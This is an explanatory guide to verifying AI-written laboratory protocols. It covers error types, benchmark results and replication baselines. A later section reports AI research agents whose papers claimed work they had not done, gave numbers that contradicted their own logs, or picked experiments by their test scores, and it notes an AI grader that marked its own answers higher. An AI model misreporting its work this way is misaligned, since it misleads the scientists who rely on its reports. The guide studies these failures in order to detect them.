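# Verifying AI-generated experimental protocols before reuse: checking written procedures against what was done in the lab

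## What a protocol check compares, and why a plausible text is not enough

A protocol is a written procedure for an experiment. It lists the materials and their quantities, the conditions (temperature, time, atmosphere, stirring) and the steps in order. The steps include post-treatment, which is everything done after the main reaction or assay step, such as quenching, washing, drying, heating under vacuum and storage. Other people rely on a protocol to repeat the work, scale it up or build a new experiment on it. Laboratories now use large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained to produce text, to write and revise protocols. Checking a protocol means comparing its parts with each other, or comparing the protocol with its sources, with the evidence of what happened in the lab, or with the outcome when somebody else follows it.

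Checking a protocol takes time. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on a September 2026 survey of 637 scientists. Of those who save time by using AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Respondents came from online panels, which may over-represent frequent AI users, and the figures cover all AI output, not only protocols.

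The very short protocol below joins a gene to a plasmid, a ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria. It was the starting point for the experiments in OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025).

- Total volume: 20 µL
- Plasmid pUC19, cut with the enzymes HindIII and KpnI: 100 ng
- Gene insert, a PCR product treated with the enzyme DpnI: 64.3 ng
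- HiFi assembly master mix, double strength: 10 µL
- 50 °C for 30 minutes, then hold at 4 °C

A reader can check some of this at a desk. Ten microlitres of a double-strength mix in a total volume of 20 microlitres gives single strength, so those two numbers agree. The list gives the DNA by mass, so the volume to pipette depends on the concentration of the reader's own stocks. It also omits the liquid that makes up the remaining volume, though a molecular biologist would add water without thinking about it.

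### Where AI enters, and what a checker can compare

A draft protocol that nobody has run has no lab record, meaning the notebook entries, instrument and robot logs, weighings, photographs, samples and files that document a run. A checker can only compare the draft with its sources and the request that prompted it, and check that it is consistent with itself. *BioMARS 2.0* (2026), for example, describes a robotic system for biological experiments that keeps the source sentences attached to each step and logs changes to values, units or meaning separately from changes of style. A person then reviews the draft before anyone uses it in the lab.

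A draft that matches its source also reproduces the source's flaws. *LabCompiler* (2026), a framework for turning protocols into executable actions, starts from the premise that a procedure with a valid goal may still contain wrong parameters, ambiguous operations or contradictory steps. Gaps in the request can also cause errors. In *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026), which tested an AI agent for automated laboratories, most errors arose because the agent made an assumption where it should have asked the scientist. In one protocol it assumed that the balance did not need zeroing, an error that only someone who knows what the scientist intended can catch.

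When a protocol is revised between runs, a checker has the previous version and the record of each version that somebody ran. In OpenAI's cloning experiments, the LLM GPT-5 proposed 8 to 10 variants of the protocol per round, human scientists carried them out, and the best results went into the next prompt. In such a loop, a result from one version can end up attached to the text of another.

A lab's materials can also change while the written protocol stays the same. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had GPT-5 design reaction mixtures for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes protein in a cell extract instead of in living cells. An automated laboratory at the company Ginkgo Bioworks ran 480 plates of these designs over six months. During that time, the team altered several stock solutions, switched to a different plasmid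 design and improved the preparation of the cell extract. A mixture from an early round and one from a late round could therefore be different procedures even if they listed identical concentrations, and comparing the lists would not reveal the difference.

When a model writes a protocol from lab records after the experiment, a checker can compare the text directly with those records, but the records still need interpretation. *Notes2Skills* (2026), which converts lab notebooks into instructions for AI agents, found that the same notes mixed observations, doubts, firm judgements and suggestions for next time. In one entry, the scientist could not tell whether a reading contained a signal. A protocol that presents such a doubt as a finding, or a suggestion as a step, departs from the record even though every part of it has a source in the notes.

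Some groups record the work on video instead. In *Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing proteomics laboratory practice*, researchers film and narrate a procedure, and an AI agent writes the protocol from the recording. They use recordings because drafts written from the model's own knowledge sometimes contained invented details. Human raters compared the resulting protocols for ten procedures with the lab's established versions and gave them an average of 4.1 out of 5. This score reflects how good the text looked to people who already knew the procedure, which is weaker evidence than a successful run by someone new to it.

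By the time a document has been drafted, revised and written up, everyone may have forgotten which numbers came from a model. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, points out that journals ask researchers whether they used AI but not which choices it shaped, and proposes that researchers keep a short record as they work. With such a record, a checker would know which comparison each statement in a protocol needs.

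### Three questions about any protocol

Everything a checker does with a protocol serves one of three questions:

1. Is the text consistent and complete in itself?
2. Does it match what people and instruments did?
3. Can another person get the result from it?

The first needs only the text and some knowledge of the field. AIchemy's *The Reproducibility Crisis in Chemistry*, a lesson in a course on managing chemistry data, includes a good exercise for it, based on a fictional procedure for coupling two compounds with a palladium catalyst. The procedure reads like any published method. The masses of both starting materials agree with their molar amounts, the reaction runs at 80 °C under nitrogen, and the extraction and drying steps are included. But the procedure gives no quantities for the catalyst or the base, lists the solvent as "DMF/water" without a ratio, and gives the reaction time as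 "overnight". AIchemy comments that such a procedure would routinely pass peer review.

Answering the second question requires the lab record, and answering the third requires running the protocol again. Ideally, this run is an independent replication, in which people who did not develop the protocol work from its text without the developers' help. A good answer to one question does not settle the others, as three small cases show.

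A protocol can be complete and still not describe what happened in the lab. Smith and colleagues planned to incubate their reactions at 30 °C for 20 hours. They report that when the laboratory was busy, some reactions stayed in for up to 30 hours, and some sets of plates went into another incubator for 6 hours with shaking. A protocol generated from the design files alone would give 20 hours for every plate, and nothing in the text would suggest an error.

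A written protocol can match the lab record perfectly and still describe an experiment that failed. In the same project, GPT-5 wrote code with a faulty conversion from nanolitres to microlitres. The resulting design passed the software's validation rules and the robots carried it out, but every well of the plate contained only glucose and ribose, so it made no protein. Smith and colleagues found fundamental design flaws in just two of the 480 plates, but they found them only after the plates had run.

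In *BioPlanner*, O'Donoghue, Shtedritski and colleagues (2023) used the LLM GPT-4 to convert 100 published biology protocols into a simple code-like form, and a laboratory scientist checked the conversions line by line. The most common error was a number without a unit. Any consistency check should flag this error, but the team judged that in most cases the omission would not stop a competent scientist from completing the work.

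A run without error messages does not settle the third question either. *AEGIS* (2026), a validation system for liquid-handling robots, targets procedures that pass the manufacturer's simulator and run to the end, yet spoil every measurement. One example is a procedure that moves a pipette tip from a DNA sample into the control that should contain no DNA.

### How complete human-written methods are

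It would be unfair to hold AI-written protocols to a standard that human authors do not meet. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers published between 2010 and 2012. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) report in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* that the team could not write a full protocol for any of the experiments from the paper and its supplements without asking the original authors.

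The size of the gaps varied:

| Clarification needed from the authors | Experiments (of 193) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Few | 17 |
| Some | 77 |
| Moderate | 60 |
| Strong | 29 |
| Extreme | 10 |

One experiment in the "few" group lacked catalogue numbers, the cell density at one step and some instrument settings. One in the "extreme" group lacked, among other things, the number of cells to inject into each mouse, the injection method and the days when the original team took measurements.

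When asked, the authors were extremely or very helpful for 79 experiments and gave no help or did not reply for 61. They answered one request for specific details by saying that "a standard procedure was used."

Even with the gaps filled and the protocols peer reviewed, 51 of the 76 experiments the team began needed changes once work was under way. The team could make the changes completely for only 21. It finished 50 experiments from 23 papers, and missing detail was only one reason for the shortfall, along with cost, delays and materials that never arrived. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) report in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* that, of the 112 effects they could judge by five yes-or-no criteria, 51 (46%) succeeded on at least three. A failed replication does not show that the original finding was false, let alone that its written method was wrong.

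These counts are a limited baseline because they cover one field and papers that are now well over a decade old. They also come from the methods sections of journal articles, which authors write under word limits, rather than from bench protocols that the same authors might have produced on request. Being more complete than a methods section is therefore a low standard for an AI-written protocol.

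The project's team could see most of the gaps and ask about them, but models also fill gaps. *Evaluating and improving AI agents for sequencing protocol understanding* (2026) reports that 88 of 100 AI reconstructions left out recoverable information and 77 added statements with no basis in the evidence. Readers who would ask about a missing temperature usually won't question an invented one. And when a model has drafted a procedure that nobody has run, there is no author who remembers the experiment and can answer questions about it.

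### Tacit knowledge

Much of what a protocol leaves out is tacit knowledge, the things practised people do without writing them down and sometimes without noticing. Some omissions are a deliberate convention. According to writing guidance from the University of York, chemists developed a very condensed style when printing was expensive, and it depends on trained readers. A chemist who reads "Heated to reflux for 1 h" knows which glassware to choose, how to assemble it and how to heat the mixture safely, but a beginner or a robot would get very little from it. Whether a text is complete therefore depends on who will use it, and a checker has to establish who that is before looking for omissions.

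Conventional wording can also hide real differences. AIchemy notes that a glovebox, a Schlenk line (glassware for handling air-sensitive compounds) and a balloon of nitrogen are all reported as "under inert atmosphere", but they do not protect a sensitive reaction equally well. The person who did the work knows which one was used, and a good notebook will record it.

Factors that nobody has identified are harder to deal with. When peer-reviewed protocols did not work as expected, Errington and colleagues considered that the effect might depend on something the original authors, the replication team and the reviewers had all missed. Comparing the written protocol with the lab record will not reveal such a factor, because it appears in neither.

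In OpenAI's cloning work, a robot and human scientists carried out the same two protocols, the standard recipe and an AI-modified one. The modified protocol did better by a similar factor, 2.39-fold for the humans and 2.13-fold for the robot, but the robot's plates had roughly a tenth as many bacterial colonies. OpenAI suggests liquid handling, temperature calibration and the finer points of handling cells by hand as areas to improve. Whether the robot reproduced the result depends on the tolerance, the range within which a result may differ and still count as a match. A lab could accept the robot's run if it only wants to know which recipe is better, but not if it needs a certain number of colonies.

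### Why resemblance to a reference text is a poor test

O'Donoghue and colleagues argued in 2023 that text-similarity scores are a poor way to compare an AI-written protocol with a trusted one for the same experiment. One such score, BLEU, comes from machine translation and counts the short runs of words that two texts share. The first problem is that small differences matter a great deal in a protocol, and these scores can miss the order of actions or the relation between substances. "Add the acid to the water" and "add the water to the acid" contain the same words, but with concentrated sulphuric acid the second can make the mixture boil and spit. The second problem is that two correct protocols may share little wording, since one author may cover in a line what another spreads over several paragraphs.

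Their alternative was to compare steps instead of words. GPT-4 turned each published protocol into a sequence of named operations. A model then received a short description of the experiment and the list of permitted operations, and had to rebuild the sequence. The team scored which operations the model picked, and separately scored their order with a normalised edit distance:

L<sub>dn</sub> = L<sub>d</sub> / N

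L<sub>d</sub> is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's sequence into the reference, and N is the number of operations in the reference. Suppose the reference for purifying DNA on a column is *lyse, bind, wash, elute*, and a model produces *lyse, wash, bind, elute*. The model's sequence has the right four operations, but correcting their order takes two substitutions, so the distance is L<sub>d</sub>/N = 2/4 = 0.5. In the lab, washing the column before the DNA has bound to it would leave contaminants in the eluted DNA.

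The measured results show the same split. When GPT-4 saw the permitted operations in roughly their original order, 91.9% of those it chose were right and the distance was 0.396. When the team shuffled the list, the distance rose to 0.722, but 92.6% of the chosen operations were right, so a score based on overlap alone would have barely changed.

Comparing steps still penalises some correct answers. In a related test, a model could lose marks for choosing an operation called Mix when the reference had MixSubstance. O'Donoghue and colleagues also asked GPT-4 whether the reference or a model's version better matched the description. It chose the model's version in 36% to 44% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. They could not tell whether the generated versions were mostly correct or GPT-4 had missed their errors. Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4, but the same ambiguity affects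 any judge whose accuracy nobody has measured.

The team also tested one generated protocol in the laboratory, a method for growing *E. coli* overnight and freezing it in glycerol for long-term storage. The bacteria grew again after thawing, which could not be determined from a text score. However, they had been frozen for only about an hour, so the test did not show whether they would survive long-term storage.

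## How AI-written procedures go wrong

Knowing the types of error to look for helps a checker more than a single score does. There are seven: missing or vague quantities, wrong conditions, unstated post-treatment, missing or misordered steps, unsupported additions, outdated product versions, and instructions for equipment that does not exist. Test sets for protocol checkers use coarser groups, such as the replaced parameters, deleted steps and contradictory steps in *LabCompiler*. The seven types overlap, since an invented temperature is both a wrong condition and an unsupported addition, but separating them is useful because they have different causes and different checks find them.

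### Missing or vague quantities

AI-written procedures can omit a volume, as in "rinse the filter with a little ethanol", or a mass, as in "add the surfactant". Models probably learn this from published methods, which often leave out the same numbers. They may also drop a number when condensing a long document. A robot will usually reject the incomplete instruction, but an experienced operator will choose a sensible amount without comment, so two laboratories that follow the same text may run different experiments.

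Most missing quantities are easy to find at a desk by listing every material and looking for an amount and a unit beside it. This check misses amounts that are present but wrong. Yeow, Xiao and colleagues describe an example in *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*. An LLM planned mixtures that a robot then tested as catalysts for releasing hydrogen from water under light. The ingredients included nanoCOFs, tiny particles of a porous, light-absorbing organic material, and a solution of H<sub>2</sub>PtCl<sub>6</sub>, which supplies platinum.

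The LLM treated the concentration of the compound, 0.0072 mg/mL, as the concentration of platinum, even though it had access to the chemical formula. Platinum makes up just under half of the compound's mass, so a volume calculated this way delivers about half the intended metal. When the team repeated the start-up stage, the LLM made the same mistake in most of the runs where it attempted such a calculation. Every volume in the plan had a number and a unit, so only someone who recalculated the platinum from the formula would have noticed the error.

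### Wrong temperature, time, concentration or atmosphere

A wrong condition is hard to spot because the sentence containing it looks complete. *Language Models Enable Data-Augmented Inorganic Materials Synthesis Planning* tested how well general-purpose LLMs from 2025 predict temperatures for calcination and sintering, two heat treatments for inorganic powders. The mean absolute errors were just under 126 °C, so some predictions were further out. The LLMs did as well as or better than specialised prediction models. But a furnace 100 °C too cool can leave starting material unreacted, and one 100 °C too hot can drive off a volatile ingredient.

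One likely cause of wrong values is that published procedures for the same material differ, and the model gives a typical value instead of the one that belongs to this procedure. Another is that nobody specified the value and the model filled it in without requesting clarification. In *From Prompts to Protocols*, an AI agent set up a series of colour-mixing experiments and arbitrarily chose which settings could take any value in a range and which could take only fixed values. The software accepted the resulting protocol because its structure was valid.

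When a procedure contains a wrong but plausible value, the run usually proceeds normally, and the operator sees a low yield, an impure product or a weak signal, all of which have many other possible causes. Reading through the procedure catches impossible values, such as heating an aqueous solution to 150 °C in an open flask. To catch a plausible wrong value, the checker has to compare it with the cited source or, after a run, with the lab record.

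### Unstated post-treatment

The nanoCOF work also shows how much processing a material can undergo after synthesis. To record spectra of the solid, the chemists neutralised the suspension, added ethanol, spun down the particles, washed them repeatedly with ethanol and freeze-dried them. For the catalysis experiments, they used the same particles without ever drying them, diluting the suspension fivefold with water and dispersing the particles with ultrasound for 15 minutes. They also bubbled nitrogen through the stock solutions and replaced them at least every four days.

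Yeow and colleagues report all of this. An AI-written summary could easily stop at the synthesis, or say that the particles were freeze-dried for the catalysis experiments, and still read like a complete method. Someone who dried the particles first might find that they clumped and would not disperse again, and would probably blame the synthesis.

Omissions like this are likely when the post-treatment is in a different document from the reaction, or when the people who did it thought it too routine to write down. The product is often the right substance but performs badly or gives a misleading measurement. For instance, a powder that still contains solvent weighs more than it should, so the yield looks higher than it is. A consistency check is of little use here because a missing step contradicts nothing in the text. The best check is to follow the physical sample through the lab record,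 from the reaction vessel to the measurement. If there is no record, an independent replication may reveal the gap, but only after the product has failed.

### Missing and misordered steps

Suppose a model drafts instructions for agar plates that call for adding ampicillin, an antibiotic, before the medium is autoclaved. The heat destroys the ampicillin, so bacteria that should have died grow, and the next day the operator finds a plate covered in colonies. A checker can catch this error without running the procedure by asking, for each step, what must already be true for it to work and whether a later step undoes its effect.

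*Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) introduced SGI-Bench, a benchmark that includes a wet-lab task. Models plan a laboratory workflow and are scored on the order of their actions and the parameters they choose. They often omitted steps, put actions in the wrong order, chose wrong parameters and merged branches of an experiment that should have stayed separate. Merging branches could mean, for example, that the untreated control receives the treatment too. The best system scored about 30 out of 100 across the whole benchmark, which also covers literature research, idea generation, computing and data interpretation, so the score is not a wet-lab error rate. The models also date from 2025, and comparing sequences can penalise a valid order that differs from the reference.

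One likely cause is that models are better at naming operations than at tracking what is in the tube. In *Evaluating and improving AI agents for sequencing protocol understanding*, four AI systems reconstructed the steps of 20 protocols. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.77 to 0.81 for the operations and their inputs and outputs, but 0.50 to 0.72 for the detailed structure of the molecules present at each stage. A model that loses track of the material can easily leave out a step that the next one depends on.

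### Unsupported additions

An unsupported addition is a statement in the protocol that neither the lab record nor a cited source supports. For example, a drafted filtration procedure might end with a cold ethanol rinse because many similar procedures include one. The rinse is harmless for most products, but it will wash away some of a product that dissolves slightly in ethanol.

An experiment in the same sequencing study suggests where such additions come from. The researchers gave three LLMs either the documents for a protocol or only its name, and asked for the structure of the finished DNA. With only the name, average similarity to the right answer rose for all three, from about 0.56–0.60 to 0.75–0.81, although the increase was statistically significant for only one of them. The number of exactly correct answers fell from four or five out of 20 to two or three. The models evidently already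 knew a lot about these methods. That knowledge gets a draft close to the truth, but it can also replace a detail in the documents with one from a related protocol.

An LLM can also add unsupported claims to the reasoning behind a protocol. By the fifteenth batch of catalyst experiments in Yeow and colleagues' study, halving the surfactant from 0.5 to 0.25 mL had cut the hydrogen output almost in half. But after that batch, the LLM wrote that small changes in platinum and surfactant gave "a relatively flat optimum plateau". It first identified the effect in its summary of batch 19. A protocol based on the earlier summary would have wrongly stated that the amount of surfactant hardly mattered.

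To find an unsupported addition, the checker has to ask for the evidence behind each statement, including the ones that look obviously right.

### Outdated products and equipment that does not exist

Manufacturers change a kit and keep its name. For example, 10x Genomics sells a 3′ gene expression kit that measures which genes are active in single cells. Version 2 labelled each molecule with a random tag 10 bases long, and version 3 lengthened the tag to 12. A draft based on the older manual would specify 26 cycles for the first read instead of the 28 that the newer kit needs. The sequencer would finish without reporting an error, but the last two bases of every tag would be missing, and the analysis might then count two different molecules as one.

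An AI-written protocol may describe an old version of a product because the model's training data contained far more text about that version than the new one, or ended before the new one came out. A reader can check this by comparing the catalogue number and version on the actual box with those in the protocol, and by consulting the manual for that version. A protocol that names the product without a version fails this check.

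AI-written procedures can include instructions for equipment that does not exist, probably because the model blends the manuals of several similar machines. A draft might tell the operator to press a red button on an instrument that has only a touchscreen. Most operators would notice and look up the right command, but one who guesses could start a different programme from the one intended. Operators can catch nearly all of these errors by walking through the text at the instrument before opening any reagents, while almost none are caught in a desk check by someone who has never used the instrument.

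### How often models omit and invent details

The clearest counts come from the failure analysis in *Evaluating and improving AI agents for sequencing protocol understanding* (October 2026). Before sequencing, laboratories build a library, a collection of DNA fragments with known sequences attached. The AI agents received the published documents for a library-building protocol, without web access, and had to work out the final structure, the short pieces of DNA used as reagents, and every intermediate molecule. Software compared 100 of these reconstructions, from ten AI systems working on the same ten protocols, with reference versions that a human expert had checked against the documents.

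| Kind of discrepancy | Reconstructions with at least one (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Wrong structure of an intermediate molecule | 100 |
| Wrong connection between steps, or wrong product kept or discarded | 100 |
| Missing information that the documents contained | 88 |
| Unsupported addition | 77 |
| Wrong operation, or operation on the wrong molecule | 24 |
| Wrong strand or orientation | 8 |

These figures count reconstructions, not errors. A reconstruction with one missing item counts the same as one with twenty, so the 88 does not mean that 88% of the information was missing. The rows also overlap, since at least 65 of the 100 reconstructions (88 + 77 − 100) both left something out and added something.

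The 100 outputs were also not independent tests, because several of the ten systems ran the same LLM inside different software. One mistake could cause another, as when a wrongly assembled molecule broke the connections to the steps around it. Some discrepancies may not be mistakes, because an agent could lose marks for describing a chemically valid intermediate that the reference version left out or represented differently. Nobody tested the reconstructions in the lab, so the counts do not show how many would have spoiled an experiment. The task was also demanding, since the agent had to infer molecules that the documents may not spell out, so the error rate for an ordinary buffer recipe could be much lower.

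Even on the simplest part of the task, three leading LLMs, each tested with and without agent software, reconstructed the final structure exactly for only three to five of 20 protocols. Trouble reading the files probably does not explain this, because standard text-extraction tools recovered all 80 DNA sequences in a separate test, although that test did not cover sequences inside figures.

The human reference versions also needed correction. Before the evaluation, the researchers audited the existing hand-made records and confirmed 69 problems, 54 of which they attributed to the people who had compiled the records. In one record, a curator had labelled a six-base code as a tag for individual molecules, when it actually identifies the well of a plate. Another problem came from the source, a published supplement that had printed a DNA primer without its first base, giving 57 bases instead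 of 58. An AI system that copied this sequence exactly would have produced a protocol that matched its source but was wrong.

Errors also vary from one attempt to the next. The researchers ran one agent three times on each of 20 protocols. Its average scores barely changed between runs, but for nine protocols the score for the operations varied by more than 0.10. Someone who has a model regenerate a faulty draft therefore cannot assume that the parts that were correct will stay correct.

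### Adapting and troubleshooting existing protocols

Scientists often adapt published protocols, and one change can require others. For instance, if they double the amount of sample, a purification column may no longer have enough capacity. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) compared published protocols with versions that scientists had modified for real experiments, and turned the differences into a benchmark of 149 questions with weighted marking criteria. At least two scientists with PhDs and laboratory experience reviewed each question. The team works at Benchling, a company whose software scientists use to record laboratory work.

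A model receives 0, 1 or 2 points for each criterion. Its score for a task is

S = Σ w<sub>i</sub>s<sub>i</sub> / (2 Σ w<sub>i</sub>)

where s<sub>i</sub> is the number of points for criterion i and w<sub>i</sub> is its weight. An answer that fully meets a criterion of weight 3 and misses one of weight 1 gets 6/8, or 75%. The missed criterion could still be the one that ruins the experiment.

Claude Opus 5 had the best average score of the nine models tested, at 59.2%, and the others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. The score is the share of available credit earned, not the share of modified protocols that would have worked. When the researchers kept only the best of ten attempts at each task, Claude Opus 5 reached 75.3%, but a scientist would benefit only if they could recognise the best attempt.

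The scores probably understate how well the models handle everyday changes, because the team chose difficult tasks and did not let the models ask questions. The team did not test human experts on the same tasks, so it is unclear what a good scientist would score. The grading is also somewhat uncertain, because an LLM, GPT-5.6 Terra, graded every answer. When Claude Opus 5 regraded 20 tasks, it gave every model higher marks, with the largest increase for its own answers.

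Singhal reports in *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* that models treated measurements as results without considering calibration, assumed a sample was pure despite visible signs that it wasn't, and missed small changes in physical technique. None of these mistakes would show up as a missing number or a contradiction, so a checker would need to ask how the instrument was calibrated and what the sample looked like.

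In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) had experts alter a working protocol, for example by changing an incubation temperature, and describe the bad result that would follow. The model then had to name the one error responsible. The benchmark contains 125 such tasks, with longer protocols than its predecessor, LAB-Bench, and open answers instead of multiple choice. Accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on LAB-Bench across all the task families the two share, which also include literature and database searches. At least part of a high score on the older test therefore came from its easier format. A laboratory can better measure how well a model finds errors if it doesn't give the model a list of possible answers.

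### A sound outline with wrong details

A model can know how to make a material in general and still get the amounts and conditions wrong. Zhang, in *A Chemically-Aware Validation Framework for Benchmarking Large Language Models in Materials Synthesis Planning*, scored these two abilities separately, using recipes for single-atom catalysts, in which individual metal atoms sit on a solid support. The framework score is a pass or fail for the overall logic of the synthesis. The detail score runs from 0 to 1 and compares each amount and condition with the published recipe. For a numerical detail, the points are

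(w / W) × (1 − |g − p| / p)

where g is the generated value, p is the published value, w is the weight of the detail and W is the sum of all the weights. The temperature, time and atmosphere of the final heating each have a weight of 3. Amounts of chemicals and the heating rate have a weight of 2, and everything else, including washing and drying, has a weight of 1.

In Zhang's worked example, a version of Llama-3-8B, a small LLM that Zhang had trained further on such recipes, wrote a procedure for an iron catalyst on a carbon support. It passed the framework test. Some of its 14 details were as follows, with W = 27:

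| Detail | Published recipe | AI-written recipe | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zinc nitrate | 0.84 g | 0.367 g | 2 | 0.032 |
| Iron nitrate | 0.014 g | 0.0191 g | 2 | 0.047 |
| Surfactant | 0.028 g | missing | 2 | 0 |
| First set of washes | five times | missing | 1 | 0 |
| Heating temperature | 900 °C | 1,000 °C | 3 | 0.099 |
| Heating time | 2 h | 2 h | 3 | 0.111 |
| Atmosphere | flowing nitrogen | air | 3 | 0 |

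The total was 0.5064, which was one of the better results, and the average over the whole test set was 0.0792. These were small models, and larger current ones would probably do much better, so the size of the gap matters less than how a recipe with the right outline can fail.

The wrong heating atmosphere is the most serious error. In nitrogen, the organic material turns into carbon, which holds the iron atoms in place. In air at 1,000 °C, the carbon burns away and leaves metal oxides. Yet a recipe loses only 3 of the 27 weighted points for this error, so a recipe with no other errors would score 0.89 but produce no usable catalyst.

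The score also treats each amount separately, while the chemistry depends on the ratios between them. The AI-written recipe has less than half the zinc and more iron, so its ratio of iron to zinc is about three times the published one. Extra iron tends to clump into particles instead of staying as single atoms. A recipe with every amount halved would lose many points even though it might still work. It is therefore better to calculate ratios before comparing individual masses.

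Zhang concludes that a model's accuracy depends more on the general reasoning it gains from broad training than on further training in the style of the field. If so, a draft that sounds like an expert's methods section is no more likely to have the right numbers than one that doesn't.

### Errors during real laboratory work

Benchmarks give a model one task at a time, but in the nanoCOF study, LLM runs planned successive batches of experiments using the accumulated results. The whole campaign came to 912 experiments, including some that human chemists designed. The supporting information has a log of the main LLM errors, which lists three major errors and five moderate ones. Yeow and colleagues called an error major if it affected later experiments and moderate if the LLM corrected it in the next batch. These counts don't give an error rate, because the log summarizes only key errors and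 a single major error can affect many experiments.

The third major error, after the platinum calculation and the false plateau, began when the team shortened the time under the lamp from 60 to 15 minutes. With the shorter time, the best mixture contained 1.25 mL of the platinum solution. In the summary of batch 29, the LLM went back to the best mixture from the 60-minute experiments, which contained 0.5 mL, and this affected all the remaining batches of that run. Each number was correct for its own experiment, so to notice the error, a checker would have had to see how long each mixture had been under the lamp.

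The moderate errors include a batch identical to the previous one and a comparison of four materials in which the amounts of the other ingredients also changed. The team attributed several errors to failures of the LLM's data-analysis tool, in some cases combined with limits on how much text the model could handle at once. A long project, a change of conditions partway through, and an analysis tool that failed to run are all warning signs for a checker, though none of them involves chemistry.

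Wrong advice also matters when the person at the bench cannot recognise it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either LLMs and the internet or the internet alone. After eight weeks, 5.2% of the LLM group and 6.6% of the internet group had completed the core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. The models frequently gave incorrect answers, but the completion rates do not measure how often, because novices can also fail with correct instructions.

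*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study by Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues for SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the conversations from that trial. It found that incorrect advice was common enough to explain part of the poor result, so a lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. It also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. Error rates from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to current models, but the types of error are still worth checking for.

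### Errors that stop a run and errors that change the result

Some errors stop a run or make it fail so obviously that nobody would use the result. Others let the run finish and change what comes out. Most of the error types can do either:

| Error type | Example that stops the run | Example that changes the result silently |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or vague quantity | A robot rejects a transfer with no volume | Two operators interpret "a few drops" of acid differently and get a different pH |
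| Wrong condition | The solvent boils away | A reaction stops early and leaves an impurity |
| Unstated post-treatment | A damp powder blocks a dispenser | Leftover solvent adds to the weighed yield |
| Missing or misordered step | The next step calls for a solution that nobody has made | Nobody takes the background reading, so every value is too high |
| Unsupported addition | The lab does not have the extra reagent | An extra wash removes some of the product |
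| Outdated product version | The kit no longer includes a component | The old settings still run on the new kit |
| Equipment that does not exist | The operator cannot find the control | The operator picks a similar setting that does something else |

An error that stops the run wastes time and sometimes expensive material, but people find it and usually correct the text. An error that lets the run finish can stay in the protocol through many repetitions, and a laboratory that follows the protocol exactly will even get consistent results. It therefore makes sense to spend most of the checking time on values that would look normal if they were wrong.

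Benchmarks with planted errors provide limited evidence about checking new protocols. Laurent and colleagues instructed experts to choose errors that would cause an unambiguous negative result, and told the model what had gone wrong. A checker given a new protocol has no such clue, and a silent error may never produce one. Silent errors also appeared in SGI-Bench's computing tasks, where much of the code that models wrote for simulated experiments ran but gave wrong results.

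Even when the model's plan is good, the equipment can also depart from it without anyone noticing. Yeow and colleagues compared the planned amounts with what their equipment dispensed. Of 4,526 liquid additions, 99.6% were within 0.125 mL of the plan, which is half the smallest step between planned volumes. Solids were much less reliable, with 40 of 143 additions off by at least 0.20 mg. That is a full step between planned masses, so the robot had in effect made a different mixture from the planned one. The team gave the LLM both the planned and the dispensed amounts so that it could interpret each result using what was in the vial.

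## Collecting the record of what was done

In the catalyst study, the team could compare planned amounts with dispensed ones because the equipment had recorded both. Most laboratories have a less complete record, spread across notebooks, instrument memory and what people remember. It is best to collect all of it before comparing it with the protocol, because some of it disappears within days and a person who starts from the protocol tends to look only for what it mentions.

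### What a check of the finished text misses

The best evidence that the record matters comes from computational research, where a project's files preserve far more of the work than a laboratory bench does. In *Into the Unknown*, a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI agents 15 open research problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and computational chemistry. The agents did all their experiments in code and produced 135 papers. An AI judge then checked each paper against its code and logs.

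It found that 114 of the 135 papers failed at least one integrity criterion. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work it had not done. Many papers had more than one problem. Someone who read only the paper could not have found a mismatch with the code and would have had little chance of finding the other problems.

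The pass rate is uncertain. A paper failed if it missed a single criterion, and the judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine agents. When Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had a second model grade 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra did. Results also varied by agent. Of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers, 11 passed, while six other agents had no passing papers.

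In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had an LLM look for flaws in machine-learning papers written by two AI research systems. The LLM was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, about the same as chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. One of the flaws was choosing which experiments to report by how well they had scored on the final test. The laboratory equivalent is a protocol based on the best of six runs that does not mention the other five, so a checker should also ask for the records of failed and abandoned runs.

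These percentages do not apply to laboratory protocols, because neither study included laboratory work. But 128 of the 135 papers lacked adequate versions of the files and records that the task required, even though a program can log everything it does, while people working at a bench have to record much of their work by hand.

### What to gather

A sensible order is to start with whatever will disappear first.

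- Talk to the operator on the day of the run if possible. Open questions work best, such as "What did you do once the reaction had finished?" A question like "Did you wash it three times?" invites a yes. Write down the answers with the date, and label them as recollections.
- Keep the empty reagent containers until someone has photographed the labels, including lot numbers and expiry dates. For solutions made in the lab, note who made them and when. Keep some of the product as well, since a retained sample can settle questions that no document can.
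- Export the readings from balances, ovens, centrifuges and other instruments. Some simple instruments store a limited number of readings and then overwrite them, a risk that MHRA's *‘GXP’ Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018), from the UK medicines regulator, covers specifically.
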